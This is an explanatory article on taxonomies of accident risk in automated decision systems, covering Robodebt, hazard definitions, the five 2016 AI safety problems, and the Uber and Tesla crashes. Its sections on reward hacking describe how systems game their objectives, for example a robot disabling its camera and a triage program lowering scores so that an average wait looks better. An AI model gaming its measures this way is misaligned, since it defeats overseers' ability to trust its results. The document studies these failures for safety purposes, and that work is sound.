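# Taxonomies of accident risk for deployed AI decision systems

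## What counts as an accident in an automated decision

A taxonomy of accident risk sorts the ways a technology can cause unintended harm. Safety engineers have long studied accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but taxonomies for software that makes decisions about people are newer. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed five accident problems for machine-learning researchers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Perset and Aranda (2024) defined "AI incident" for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. These events are often undramatic. An office stops a benefit that it owes, a hospital gives a sick patient too low a priority, or a car brakes too late.

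### Automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes a decision about a person or a physical action. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal rules can apply even to a system that only produces a score, a summary or a recommendation for an officer to consider when deciding a case. Amodei and colleagues thought that a system which only outputs a recommendation typically has limited potential to cause harm, compared with one that controls an industrial process. That is plausible for speech systems, which were their example, but it applies poorly to a welfare office, where an officer with hundreds of open files may have little to go on except the score.

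The software also does not have to use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from examples. It can be a rules-based system, in which a programmer writes the rule. The Canadian directive covers both, and the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists rules-based systems and regression alongside predictive analytics. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee chapter, points out that the practice is older than artificial intelligence and cites the national ombudsman's example of a program that uses a formula to calculate a rate of payment.

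The best-known case of harm from a fixed rule is also Australian. Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments, and it ran in several versions between 2015 and 2019. It averaged a person's yearly income from tax records over the fortnights of the year, and treated the gap between that average and the income the person had declared as evidence of a debt. The average is wrong for anyone with irregular work. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reported in July 2023 that the mechanism was "neither fair nor legal", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. The government had expected to save money, but AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the eventual cost at about A$565 million.

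The Robodebt scheme used no learned model. The Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) emphasizes this. An AI research centre has an obvious interest in doing so, but a technology lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* agrees that the scheme was not technically an AI system. A taxonomy limited to machine learning would therefore exclude one of the most harmful automated decisions on record.

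### One small example

A single invented case can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. A city benefits office pays 10,000 claims a month, and 200 of them are too high. The office buys a model to find those 200.

The supplier feeds the model *training data*, which consists of several thousand old claims, each marked to show whether an auditor ever recorded an overpayment. The *objective*, meaning the quantity or rule that a system has to satisfy or maximise, is the share of old claims that the model labels correctly. The auditor's mark is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the office cares about, which is whether the claimant owes money. The mark may not match what the claimant owes. If auditors looked harder at some neighbourhoods than at others, claims from those neighbourhoods will carry more marks for the same number of real overpayments, and the model will learn to rate claims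 from there as more likely to be overpaid.

Suppose that the model, once in use, gives these results in a month:

| | Claimant owes money | Claimant owes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the claim | 150 | 350 |
| Model passes the claim | 50 | 9,450 |

The 350 people the model flags who owe nothing are *false positives*, and the 50 overpayments it misses are *false negatives*. The model is right about 9,600 of the 10,000 claims, so the supplier can truthfully advertise 96 per cent accuracy, even though seven in ten of the people the model flags have done nothing wrong. A program that flagged nobody would be right 98 per cent of the time. Making the model more cautious about flagging people usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Because false positives harm claimants and false negatives lose the treasury money, the office is deciding who gets hurt when it chooses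 how cautious the model should be.

Proxies also fail this way in real systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an American healthcare model used patients' past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. The model underestimated the needs of Black patients because less money had been spent on them for equivalent conditions.

### Harm, hazard and incident

Perset and Aranda recognise four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property (including financial loss), communities or the environment. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms.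 They include a "series of events" because small incidents can add up to a serious one. This suits automated decisions, since a faulty rule in a benefits system tends to do modest damage thousands of times.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. How loosely to read "can" is a matter of dispute. Perset and Aranda count anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a leading figure in system safety, thinks this sort of wording too generous, because nearly every state of a working system could lead to an accident. An aeroplane in the air could crash, and no designer can do much with that fact. In Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) a hazard is a state that, together with some worst-case set of outside conditions, will lead to a loss, and for practical purposes she limits it to states that the system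 should never be in. Two aircraft in the sky are no hazard; two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are. She writes the relation as a sum:

hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)

In the benefits office, the hazard is a stopped payment on a correct claim. The environmental conditions are a household without savings and a rent day. They are separated because the office can avoid stopping correct payments but cannot give its claimants savings. Leveson admits that the analyst decides where to draw the boundary of "the system". That decision also shifts a good deal of responsibility. If an office draws the boundary around the software alone, it treats the household's rent day as outside its responsibility.

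The word *incident* causes needless confusion. Suppose a caseworker notices a wrongly stopped payment and restores it the day before rent is due. Perset and Aranda would call this near miss a hazard, since no harm followed. Leveson would call it an incident, which she defines as an event without a loss. Anyone who collects reports needs a term that covers both near misses and harm, so it is practical to define an incident broadly, as a recorded event in which a system caused harm or nearly did.

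Deliberate harm needs separate terms. *Misuse* is the unethical use of a system. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) treats malicious use as the clearest case, such as faking a video for political disruption. An *attack* is interference intended to make a system fail. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes how researchers got computer vision software to ignore stop signs by putting a few small stickers on them. It discusses this example alongside innocent sensor faults because bad input causes the software to fail in both cases. This grouping makes sense for engineering, but it complicates counting accidents. The OECD definition creates the same problem because it counts intentional misuse as "use", so a tally of OECD incidents is larger than a tally of accidents.

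Carelessness falls somewhere between accident and misuse, and some people dislike the word "accident" because it seems to excuse the careless. In the comments under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong forum post about existential risk, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that, for products in use, calling something an accident does not excuse those responsible. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, he points out, and still blame Boeing for them.

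### Departure from intent, or loss

Amodei and colleagues define an accident by what the designer intended. Somebody had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the resulting system "produced harmful and unexpected results". Leveson defines an accident by its outcome, as an undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The loss may be a death, pollution or a failed mission, and stakeholders must agree beforehand which losses they refuse to accept. Unlike Amodei and colleagues' definition, an earlier version of Leveson's, which Peter Ladkin quotes from her 1995 work, doesn't require surprise, because it describes the event as undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected".

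In the benefits office, the manager who designed the procedure has the software stop payment on every flagged claim immediately and gives her staff six weeks to check each one. She knows from the table that each month about 350 households will go without money the office owes them, but she judges that they can borrow for six weeks and approves the procedure. The software does what she ordered. In the third month, a landlord evicts one of these households.

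This is hard to call an accident under the intent definition, because the system performed the task its designer had in mind and she expected the wrongful stops. One could reply that she did not expect the eviction, but then the answer depends on how finely one describes what she foresaw, which is an awkward basis for a definition. Under the loss definition it is an accident, because nobody planned or wanted the eviction, and whether anyone foresaw it does not matter. But this holds only if someone put "a household loses its home" on the list of unacceptable losses, and if only the treasury and the supplier drew up that list, they may have left it off.

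The two definitions lead investigators to look in different places after a loss. Someone who uses the intent definition will examine the objective, the training data and the code, and in this case will find that they worked as specified. Someone who uses the loss definition will also examine the six weeks and the manager's estimate of what a poor household can borrow. Safety engineers insist on this wider search because they have seen so many losses in which nothing broke. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Although every part worked as designed, the device disabled the cars when a ferry carrying them moved, and ferry traffic stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

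Robodebt looks more like the ferry than like a malfunction, and the same is probably true of many harmful decisions in public administration. That is a reason to prefer the loss definition for this subject. However, Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* also counts intentional losses as accidents, which would include a successful attack. A workable definition would exclude attacks but otherwise stay as broad as hers, so that an accident is any unintended harm involving an automated decision system, whether or not somebody foresaw it.

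### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the common division of AI risk into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer who should have been more careful or a malicious user who should not have had access. They add a third perspective, *structure*, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people build and use a technology. The accident and misuse perspectives are useful when a change in one person's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely, but the cause is structural if another person in the same position would have run about the same risk. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope got so steep than what set it off.

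Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision software, but in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A more competent engineer might have helped, but the next engineer would still have faced the same pressure.

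The crash was an accident, because the harm was unintended, but it also had structural causes. Structure therefore works better as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer it, than as a category that excludes them. Some structural risks involve no accident, for instance when AI makes nuclear deterrence less stable without any system malfunctioning, but those are remote from a decision about one person's benefit.

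### What a taxonomy can sort by

Anyone who classifies accidents has to choose a basis, and there are three common ones.

Sorting by *cause* groups events that went wrong for the same kind of reason. Arnold and Toner use three causes: the system meets inputs it cannot handle (robustness), it pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended (specification), or nobody can adequately monitor or control it in operation (assurance). Engineers need this grouping because the remedies differ. More varied test data, for example, will not fix a system with the wrong objective. The drawback is that sorting by cause requires knowing what happened inside the system, and investigators often do not know. Arnold and Toner avoid this problem because they illustrate their causes with invented scenarios, most of them modelled on real events, in which the cause is known from the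 start.

Sorting by *stage* means classifying accidents by where the trouble began in building or running the system. Amodei and colleagues arrange their five problems this way. The designer may write down the wrong objective, have a sound way of judging results that is impractical to apply often, or specify the right objective but let the system learn badly. Sorting by stage helps establish who should have caught the error and when, which matters a good deal if one organisation built the system and another runs it.

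Regulators mostly want events sorted by type of *harm*. The OECD's four kinds of harm belong here, as do its grades of severity, which rise from an incident to a serious incident to a disaster that may exceed a community's capacity to cope. *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds dimensions such as geographic scale, reversibility and the potential to recur. A regulator can use such grades to decide which events a company must report and to compare hospitals with police forces. An outsider can often apply them from a newspaper story, without seeing any code.

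Each scheme can classify the evicted family's case, at least in part. The harm is financial and perhaps psychological. It arose at deployment, when the manager ordered payments to stop before anyone had checked them, and possibly also earlier, when the supplier chose auditors' marks as its training data. The cause is harder to classify. "Specification" is the closest of Arnold and Toner's three categories if the auditors' marks led the model to select this household, but their scheme has no obvious category for a manager who overestimated how much poor people can borrow.

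## The 2016 list of five accident problems

Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the best-known scheme for sorting accidents by stage, in June 2016. Public discussion of AI accidents at the time was largely about imagined superintelligent machines. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called most of the earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper presents five problems, chosen so that machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on them immediately, and illustrates them with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

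Much of the paper concerns *reinforcement learning*, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The rule that computes the reward is the agent's objective. Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to matter more as reinforcement learning spread and as agents worked in more complicated surroundings with less supervision.

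### The sorting rule

One way to classify an accident is to ask whether the system would still have done harm if it had learned perfectly from unlimited data. If so, the designer gave it the wrong objective, and the accident is a negative side effect or a case of reward hacking. If not, the objective was right and the learning was at fault, as in problems of safe exploration and distributional shift. Scalable oversight falls between these two groups because the system has to extrapolate from the few judgements the designer can provide.

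The experiment is easy to run on an invented robot, but for a real system it may be unclear what a perfectly trained version would have done. The categories also overlap, because a designer who finds the right objective too hard to evaluate will use an easier one, which makes side effects and reward hacking more likely.

### Negative side effects

A negative side effect is harm to something the objective leaves out. Suppose the designer rewards the robot for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in the way. Going round the vase takes longer, so the robot knocks it over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short-circuit sockets or damage walls in the office, and nobody can list everything. An agent that maximises its reward may seriously damage an unlisted object for a tiny gain on the task.

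The obvious general remedy is to penalise change itself. Write s₀ for the state of the office at the start, sₜ for its state at time t, and d for some measure of the distance between two states. The agent then maximises

task reward − λ · d(sₜ, s₀)

where λ sets how heavily change counts. Unfortunately the office also changes without the robot. People move chairs and leave coffee cups about, and under this penalty the robot gains by stopping them. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider a different baseline, the state the office would have reached if the robot had stood still. That takes other people's changes out of the sum, but standing still is not always harmless, for instance halfway through carrying a heavy box. Somebody must also choose d, and the choice may decide whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as constantly changing.

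Another idea is to penalise the agent's influence over its surroundings. One existing measure, *empowerment*, is how much control, in bits, an agent's choice of action gives it over what happens next. A button that cuts the power to a million houses scores only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. An agent penalised for empowerment might also smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

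### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the system scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The robot that breaks the vase still moves the box, but a system that hacks its reward may not do its job at all. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes to clean.

The reward a designer can measure may closely track what she wants across everything a robot ordinarily does. But a robot that maximises the reward will favour any action that raises it, including actions that do nothing for what she wants. Suppose the designer notices that an office gets cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure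 when people make it a target.

Capping the reward removes the gain from extremely high scores, but it doesn't stop a cleaning robot from turning off its camera to avoid seeing mess, because this earns only the ordinary score for a clean room. Combining several different rewards makes cheating harder, unless one trick raises them all.

Amodei and colleagues argue that these blunders have common causes, so they can't be blamed simply on individual designers who should have written better objectives. The robot has to judge the state of the office from its camera's partial view, and most tasks outside computer games have the same limitation. This is a good argument, though the evidence in 2016 came mostly from laboratories. In one of their examples, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit that kept time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby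 PC.

### Scalable oversight

The standard that matters for the cleaning robot may be how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody will do that for every training run. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside mobile phones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people what they have lost, but it can't ask about every object.

Amodei and colleagues state the problem in terms of *episodes*, each of which is one complete attempt at the task. The designer judges the agent on its total reward over N episodes,

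r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

but the agent sees the reward in only a few of them. In an experiment that they propose, it sees a random tenth.

An agent that learns only from episodes where it can see the reward learns very slowly. If the designer fills the gaps with a signal that is easy to measure, such as visible dirt, the robot can break the vase and sweep the dirt under the rug without penalty. Amodei and colleagues would rather have the agent learn which of these signals predict the result of a thorough inspection, and when. Hiding dirt would stop visible dirt from predicting that result, so they expect such an agent to avoid it. That seems right only if the thorough inspections sometimes include a look under the rug.

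### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something dangerous. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Concrete AI Safety Problems* (2016), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, gives the example of an agent that must learn to navigate its environment without ever falling off a ledge.

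A common method of exploring, called epsilon-greedy, shows the size of the problem. The agent usually takes the action that looks best, and with a small probability ε it takes one at random. Suppose that ε is 5 per cent and the robot always has 20 actions available, one of them disastrous. The chance of disaster at each step is 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.25 per cent. Over 1,000 steps it is

1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

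In practice, programmers write rules in advance to prevent disasters. For example, they can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, whatever it was trying to learn. This works well if only a few things can go wrong and the programmers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Asking a person to approve each risky action raises the oversight problem again, since there may be too many actions or too little time to judge them. Simulators help, but they represent the real world imperfectly.

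### Distributional shift

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the cases it meets in use. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use harsh cleaning materials in an office, or wash the office dog with soap. The designer wants the system to do well on the new cases anyway, and to recognise when it is doing badly. Speech recognition systems often fail to do either. One trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its mistakes.

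A natural correction weights each training example by p₁(x)/p₀(x), so that an input twice as common in use as in training counts double. This assumes that the same input has the same distribution of correct answers in both settings, or p₀(y|x) = p₁(y|x). Testing the assumption requires correct answers from the new setting, and the designer usually has few or none. If the two input distributions differ greatly, a few examples get most of the weight and the estimate becomes very unstable. Reweighting also cannot account for inputs that never occurred in training.

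### A hospital triage score

A more ordinary decision system can run into all five problems. For example, an emergency department that sees 200 patients a day might use a program to score each patient's urgency from 0 to 100, based on age, symptoms and pulse, and put the patients in order. The program adjusts both the scores and the order to minimise the average wait of patients who score above 70.

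That objective leaves out patients who score below 70. A woman with a broken wrist scores 30, and the program will keep her waiting another hour if this saves a sicker patient a minute. She goes home untreated after eleven hours, which is a negative side effect. The hospital could penalise departures from the old queue, but this would also penalise moving urgent patients forward, which is what it bought the program to do.

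The program can also hack its reward. On a typical day, 40 patients score above 70. Thirty wait 20 minutes and ten wait an hour, so their average wait is 30 minutes. If the program lowers those ten patients' scores to 69, the average wait for patients scoring above 70 falls to 20 minutes, although no patient sees a doctor sooner.

Only senior doctors with the complete file can judge whether a patient got the right priority, and they can review only ten of the hospital's 1,400 cases a week. If the program makes a grave error in one case out of 200, it makes seven a week, and ten random weekly reviews will find one about every 20 weeks. For daily feedback, the hospital relies on whether the patient came back within a week. The program therefore counts patients who died at home as successes, because they did not come back.

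To learn who can safely wait, the program moves one patient in 100 down the queue at random, which makes 730 trials a year. If the delay harms one patient in 50, the trials harm about 15 people a year. A rule against delaying anyone with chest pain covers only a danger that somebody anticipated, so it would not protect a man with meningitis who arrives complaining of a headache. The problem of safe exploration disappears if the program stops learning before the hospital installs it, so it probably applies to fewer decision systems than the other four problems.

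Then a hospital in a seaside town buys the program. Patients over 80 made up 2 per cent of the records it was trained on, but they make up 20 per cent of the patients arriving at this hospital. Counting each of those patients' records ten times corrects the proportions, but it does not help if ambulances there take an hour longer, so that the same pulse on arrival means a sicker patient.

### What the list left out

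Amodei and colleagues deliberately set aside privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, though they supported work on all of these and acknowledged that many of them overlap with accidents. The overlap is large when systems make decisions about people. Arnold and Toner illustrate distributional shift with a hypothetical skin-cancer app that misses cancers on dark skin because its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. This failure is an accident under the 2016 definition, but it is also a fairness problem. Counting such failures only as fairness problems will undercount accidents in medicine and welfare.

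The list also assumes that the system is implemented competently. The paper's definition of an accident mentions implementation errors, but none of the five problems covers them, so the list has no category for a triage program that mixes up two patients' files because of an ordinary bug. The list assumes a well-meaning designer too. Each problem is about getting a system to do what its designer intended, which excludes the case of the benefits manager who knew that her procedure would stop 350 correct payments a month.

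Finally, the running example is one robot cleaning one office, and other people appear mostly as owners of the vases or judges of the cleaning. It leaves out cases like a nurse who has stopped checking the scores, or two hospitals whose programs send ambulances to each other. These omissions are reasonable in a research agenda, since a machine-learning laboratory can't experiment with a hospital's staffing. They matter more when people use the list to classify accidents, and researchers who later applied it to recorded failures had to revise it.

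### Later versions

Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017), at the AI company DeepMind, built a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents and sorted safety problems by a clearer rule. In each world, the agent receives a reward, while a performance function that it cannot observe measures whether it behaves safely. A problem is one of *specification* if the two functions differ, and of *robustness* if they match but the agent can still go wrong. Experimenters can apply this rule because they wrote both functions, but the hospital has no performance function and must rely on its ten reviews a week.

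In 2018 DeepMind's safety team published a classification with a third category, *assurance* (monitoring and control in operation), and Arnold and Toner took their three causes of failure from it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published their brief, uses the same three headings in an introductory overview, which explicitly excludes how to fit a system into existing networks and how to train its operators. Arnold and Toner cover some of this. Under assurance they include operators who come to trust a reliable system and stop watching it. They also name conditions that make accidents more likely or more severe, such as competitive pressure, untrained users and the use of a single model in many places, since a flaw in the triage score does far more damage if a hundred hospitals use it.

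*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revises and expands the 2016 list. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both papers. The 2021 list has four areas: robustness to rare events and attacks; monitoring; *alignment* (giving systems the right objectives and having them pursue these safely); and *systemic safety*, which concerns the surroundings in which people run a system.

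| 2016 problem | Specification, robustness, assurance | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Specification | Alignment, as "unintended consequences" |
| Reward hacking | Specification | Alignment, as "proxy gaming" |
| Scalable oversight | Specification in training, assurance in use | No heading; partly proxy gaming, partly monitoring |
| Safe exploration | Robustness | No heading; closest to the advice on cautious agents, under alignment |
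| Distributional shift | Robustness | Robustness and monitoring |

The newer list is wider, but it is less suitable for sorting accidents because it mixes them with attacks. Its section on systemic safety develops two topics, machine learning for cyber defence and machine learning to help leaders forecast and decide, although the name also seems to cover problems such as understaffed wards and rushed managers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this section is incomplete and say they chose technical topics because they expected technical readers.

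In an appendix, they rate twelve problems by importance, neglect and tractability. Unintended consequences, which developed from the earlier problem of negative side effects, has the highest rating for neglect and the lowest for tractability. On their scale, these ratings mean that leading conferences published few papers on it and that even a large research effort was unlikely to achieve much yet.

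## How the list was revised after real failures

Hendrycks and colleagues revised the 2016 list to guide research. Others revised it to explain what goes wrong in hospitals, cars and public offices. Four of these revisions date from 2019 to 2025. The earliest kept all five problems under nearly the same names, and the latest kept none.

### A version for hospitals

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven issues for hospital safety staff, who often have to judge medical software from research papers. It sorts the issues by how soon hospitals would face them. Challen and colleagues expected medical software to become steadily more independent, so the list also runs from programs that classify patients to programs that treat them.

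| When | Kind of system | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Classifies patients, for example by reading scans | Distributional shift; insensitivity to impact; black-box decisions; unsafe failure mode |
| Medium term | Recommends treatment | Automation complacency; reinforcement of outmoded practice; self-fulfilling prediction |
| Long term | Acts by itself and keeps learning | Negative side effects; reward hacking; unsafe exploration; unscalable oversight |

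Several of the new items concern the way doctors work. *Insensitivity to impact* means that a program does not account for how much worse one kind of error is than another. Doctors who are unsure about a mole tend to call it malignant, which lowers their measured accuracy but protects patients. Nothing makes a program optimized only for accuracy do the same. A *self-fulfilling prediction* can occur when a program predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, and their doctors therefore give them palliative care instead of trying to cure them. The program is then trained on their deaths, which reinforces the original prediction.

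Distributional shift is the only 2016 problem in the short-term group, and Challen and colleagues had medical evidence for it. A model that predicted acute kidney injury gave more false alarms as the condition became rarer. A program for reading eye scans worked with one scanner but not with another, and its developers had to adjust the images before it would work with both.

Challen and colleagues had to imagine cases for the other four problems. A program that controls a patient's drip of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, might be rewarded based on a regular blood test. It could learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test, which would produce good results without keeping the patient's clotting stable in between (reward hacking). It could also try dangerously large doses to test whether they work faster (unsafe exploration). A ventilator program could keep a patient's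 oxygen up in the short term but cause lasting lung damage, and an insulin pump could require its user to report every detail of every meal. Challen and colleagues called these four problems "merely theoretical in medicine", but noted that researchers had observed them in test environments.

This was fair under their definitions, because they reserved reward hacking for systems that keep learning, and hospitals had hardly any. But the healthcare model that used past costs as a proxy for illness had a closely related fault, and it underestimated Black patients' needs even without continued learning. At least part of what the 2016 paper warned about was already happening in medicine.

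### The Uber and Tesla crashes

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) found real cases that fitted the original definitions of three of the five problems, and examined what each definition failed to capture. They did not test the other two, reward hacking and distributional shift. They wrote the paper for a workshop in 2020, when both worked at the AI Now Institute, a New York University centre that studies the social effects of AI.

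For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal car crashes, including the Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used to illustrate structural causes. Companies that develop driving software collect data on public roads, which also puts other road users at risk. In Raji and Dobbe's view, both cars were effectively in public beta testing, and their makers should have expected them to fail.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles per hour when a woman began to push her bicycle across the road. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her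 path correctly. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent one, and Uber had designed it to leave such emergencies to the person in the driver's seat. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brake without fully replacing them.

The operator was looking down towards her phone, and Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on it. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Fortune also reported that Uber had cut back to one operator per test car less than five months earlier, and that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

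Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards, but rarely did. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and weak measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Raji and Dobbe inaccurately write that the NTSB declared Uber's safety culture the official cause.

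The organisation mattered a great deal, but the software mattered too. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's claim about its own product, but if it is true, a purely technical improvement would probably have saved her.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) covers the other crash, in which a Tesla Model S hit a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. The driver had used Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. Autopilot did not slow down for the trailer because, according to Raji and Dobbe, it failed to distinguish the trailer's white side from the sky. The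 driver did not brake either, though he could have at any time. AI safety researchers had worked on ensuring that a person can always stop a system, a property they call *safe interruptibility*. The driver's ability to brake gave the Tesla something like this property, but it did not prevent his death.

Raji and Dobbe describe the driver as too terrified to act. The NTSB instead attributed his lack of reaction to inattention caused by overreliance on the automation. It also named the truck driver's failure to give way as part of the probable cause, which Raji and Dobbe leave out. Their main point still holds, because a second driver made the same mistake three years later in an almost identical accident, which makes it hard to blame one man's carelessness. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* concerns a Tesla Model 3 that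 drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, killing its driver. The NTSB again found that a truck driver had failed to give way and that the car's driver had relied too much on automation.

### The Netflix Prize and IBM Watson

Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as their example of negative side effects. Netflix gave contestants supposedly anonymous records of its subscribers' ratings, and researchers showed how to identify people in them. Subscribers sued, and Netflix cancelled a further contest.

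The 2016 list assumes a well-meaning designer, but Raji and Dobbe argue that a company may know about the harm and accept it, because it benefits from better recommendations while its subscribers lose privacy. They doubt that Netflix would have backed down without America's unusually strict law on video records. They add that this harm came from building the model, before it had recommended anything. Other downsides of building models include poorly paid workers having to label disturbing material, and the energy that computers use.

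This case is a weak test of the 2016 definition, because Amodei and colleagues were concerned with what an agent does to its surroundings and had explicitly set privacy aside. It shows that their list is too narrow for anyone who wants to count all the harm a system does, but they would not have disputed that.

The example for scalable oversight was a tool for cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years in an adviser based on IBM's Watson software. According to Raji and Dobbe, privacy law kept Watson from using patients' records, so it used official guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. Its advice was often too general to help, and it could not keep up with sudden changes in medicine. Regulators approved a new drug for tumours with a particular genetic mutation based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom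 had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. Challen and colleagues call this problem "reinforcement of outmoded practice".

Raji and Dobbe date the drug's discovery to 2018 but cite a 2017 article for the end of the MD Anderson programme, so the drug cannot have caused the programme to end. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a later paper with Raji again as lead author, gives a different account. It reports that IBM did work with MD Anderson's records of leukaemia patients, but that the software could not reliably extract the order of treatments from doctors' fragmented notes. In both versions the hospital got nothing usable for its money. Whether the software lacked the data or could not read it matters for classification, since a hospital could fix a lack of data by granting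 access.

Raji and Dobbe draw three conclusions from the four cases. Researchers should study mistakes in building, testing and maintaining systems as well as flaws in theoretical design. They should check their safety problems against real cases instead of relying on theory. They should also consider everyone a system affects, because a system can match its designer's intent and still do harm. Raji and Dobbe call for a *sociotechnical* approach, which covers the software and the people, organisations and rules around it.

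### Products that do not work

Raji and colleagues started from recorded cases instead of the 2016 definitions. They used the AIAAIC repository, a public spreadsheet that journalists contribute to, which listed more than 800 AI incidents and controversies. They kept cases where the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and where its failure had caused the reported harm, leaving 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They tagged each case with the element that had failed, then merged and regrouped the tags into four groups.

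*Impossible tasks* are tasks that no software could do. The idea may be unsound, such as identifying criminals by their faces, or the necessary data may not exist, such as accurate records of where all crimes happen. *Engineering failures* include unsuitable designs, careless implementation and missing safety features. *Post-deployment failures* occur when conditions change, someone attacks the system, or people use it in ways its designers did not plan for. *Communication failures* occur when companies or researchers make false claims about a product, or sell it for a purpose it cannot reliably serve.

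Raji and colleagues think most discussion of AI assumes, without saying so, that the products work. People then debate how to balance accuracy against fairness, or whether a powerful system might fall into the wrong hands. If a product does not work, there is much less to balance, and ordinary law on deceptive advertising, warranties and defective goods may be enough to deal with it. They concede that the last is uncertain, because at the time of writing defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States.

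Their scheme reclassifies the Uber and Tesla crashes, which had illustrated safe exploration, as examples of missing safety features. It treats Watson partly as an impossible task, given the state of American medical records, and partly as a product that IBM oversold. "Missing safety features" is a more useful label than "safe exploration" for preventing the next crash, since it directs an engineer to look for a missing alert or a disabled brake. Every test car on a public road is exploring, so the older label doesn't distinguish the cars that crash from those that don't.

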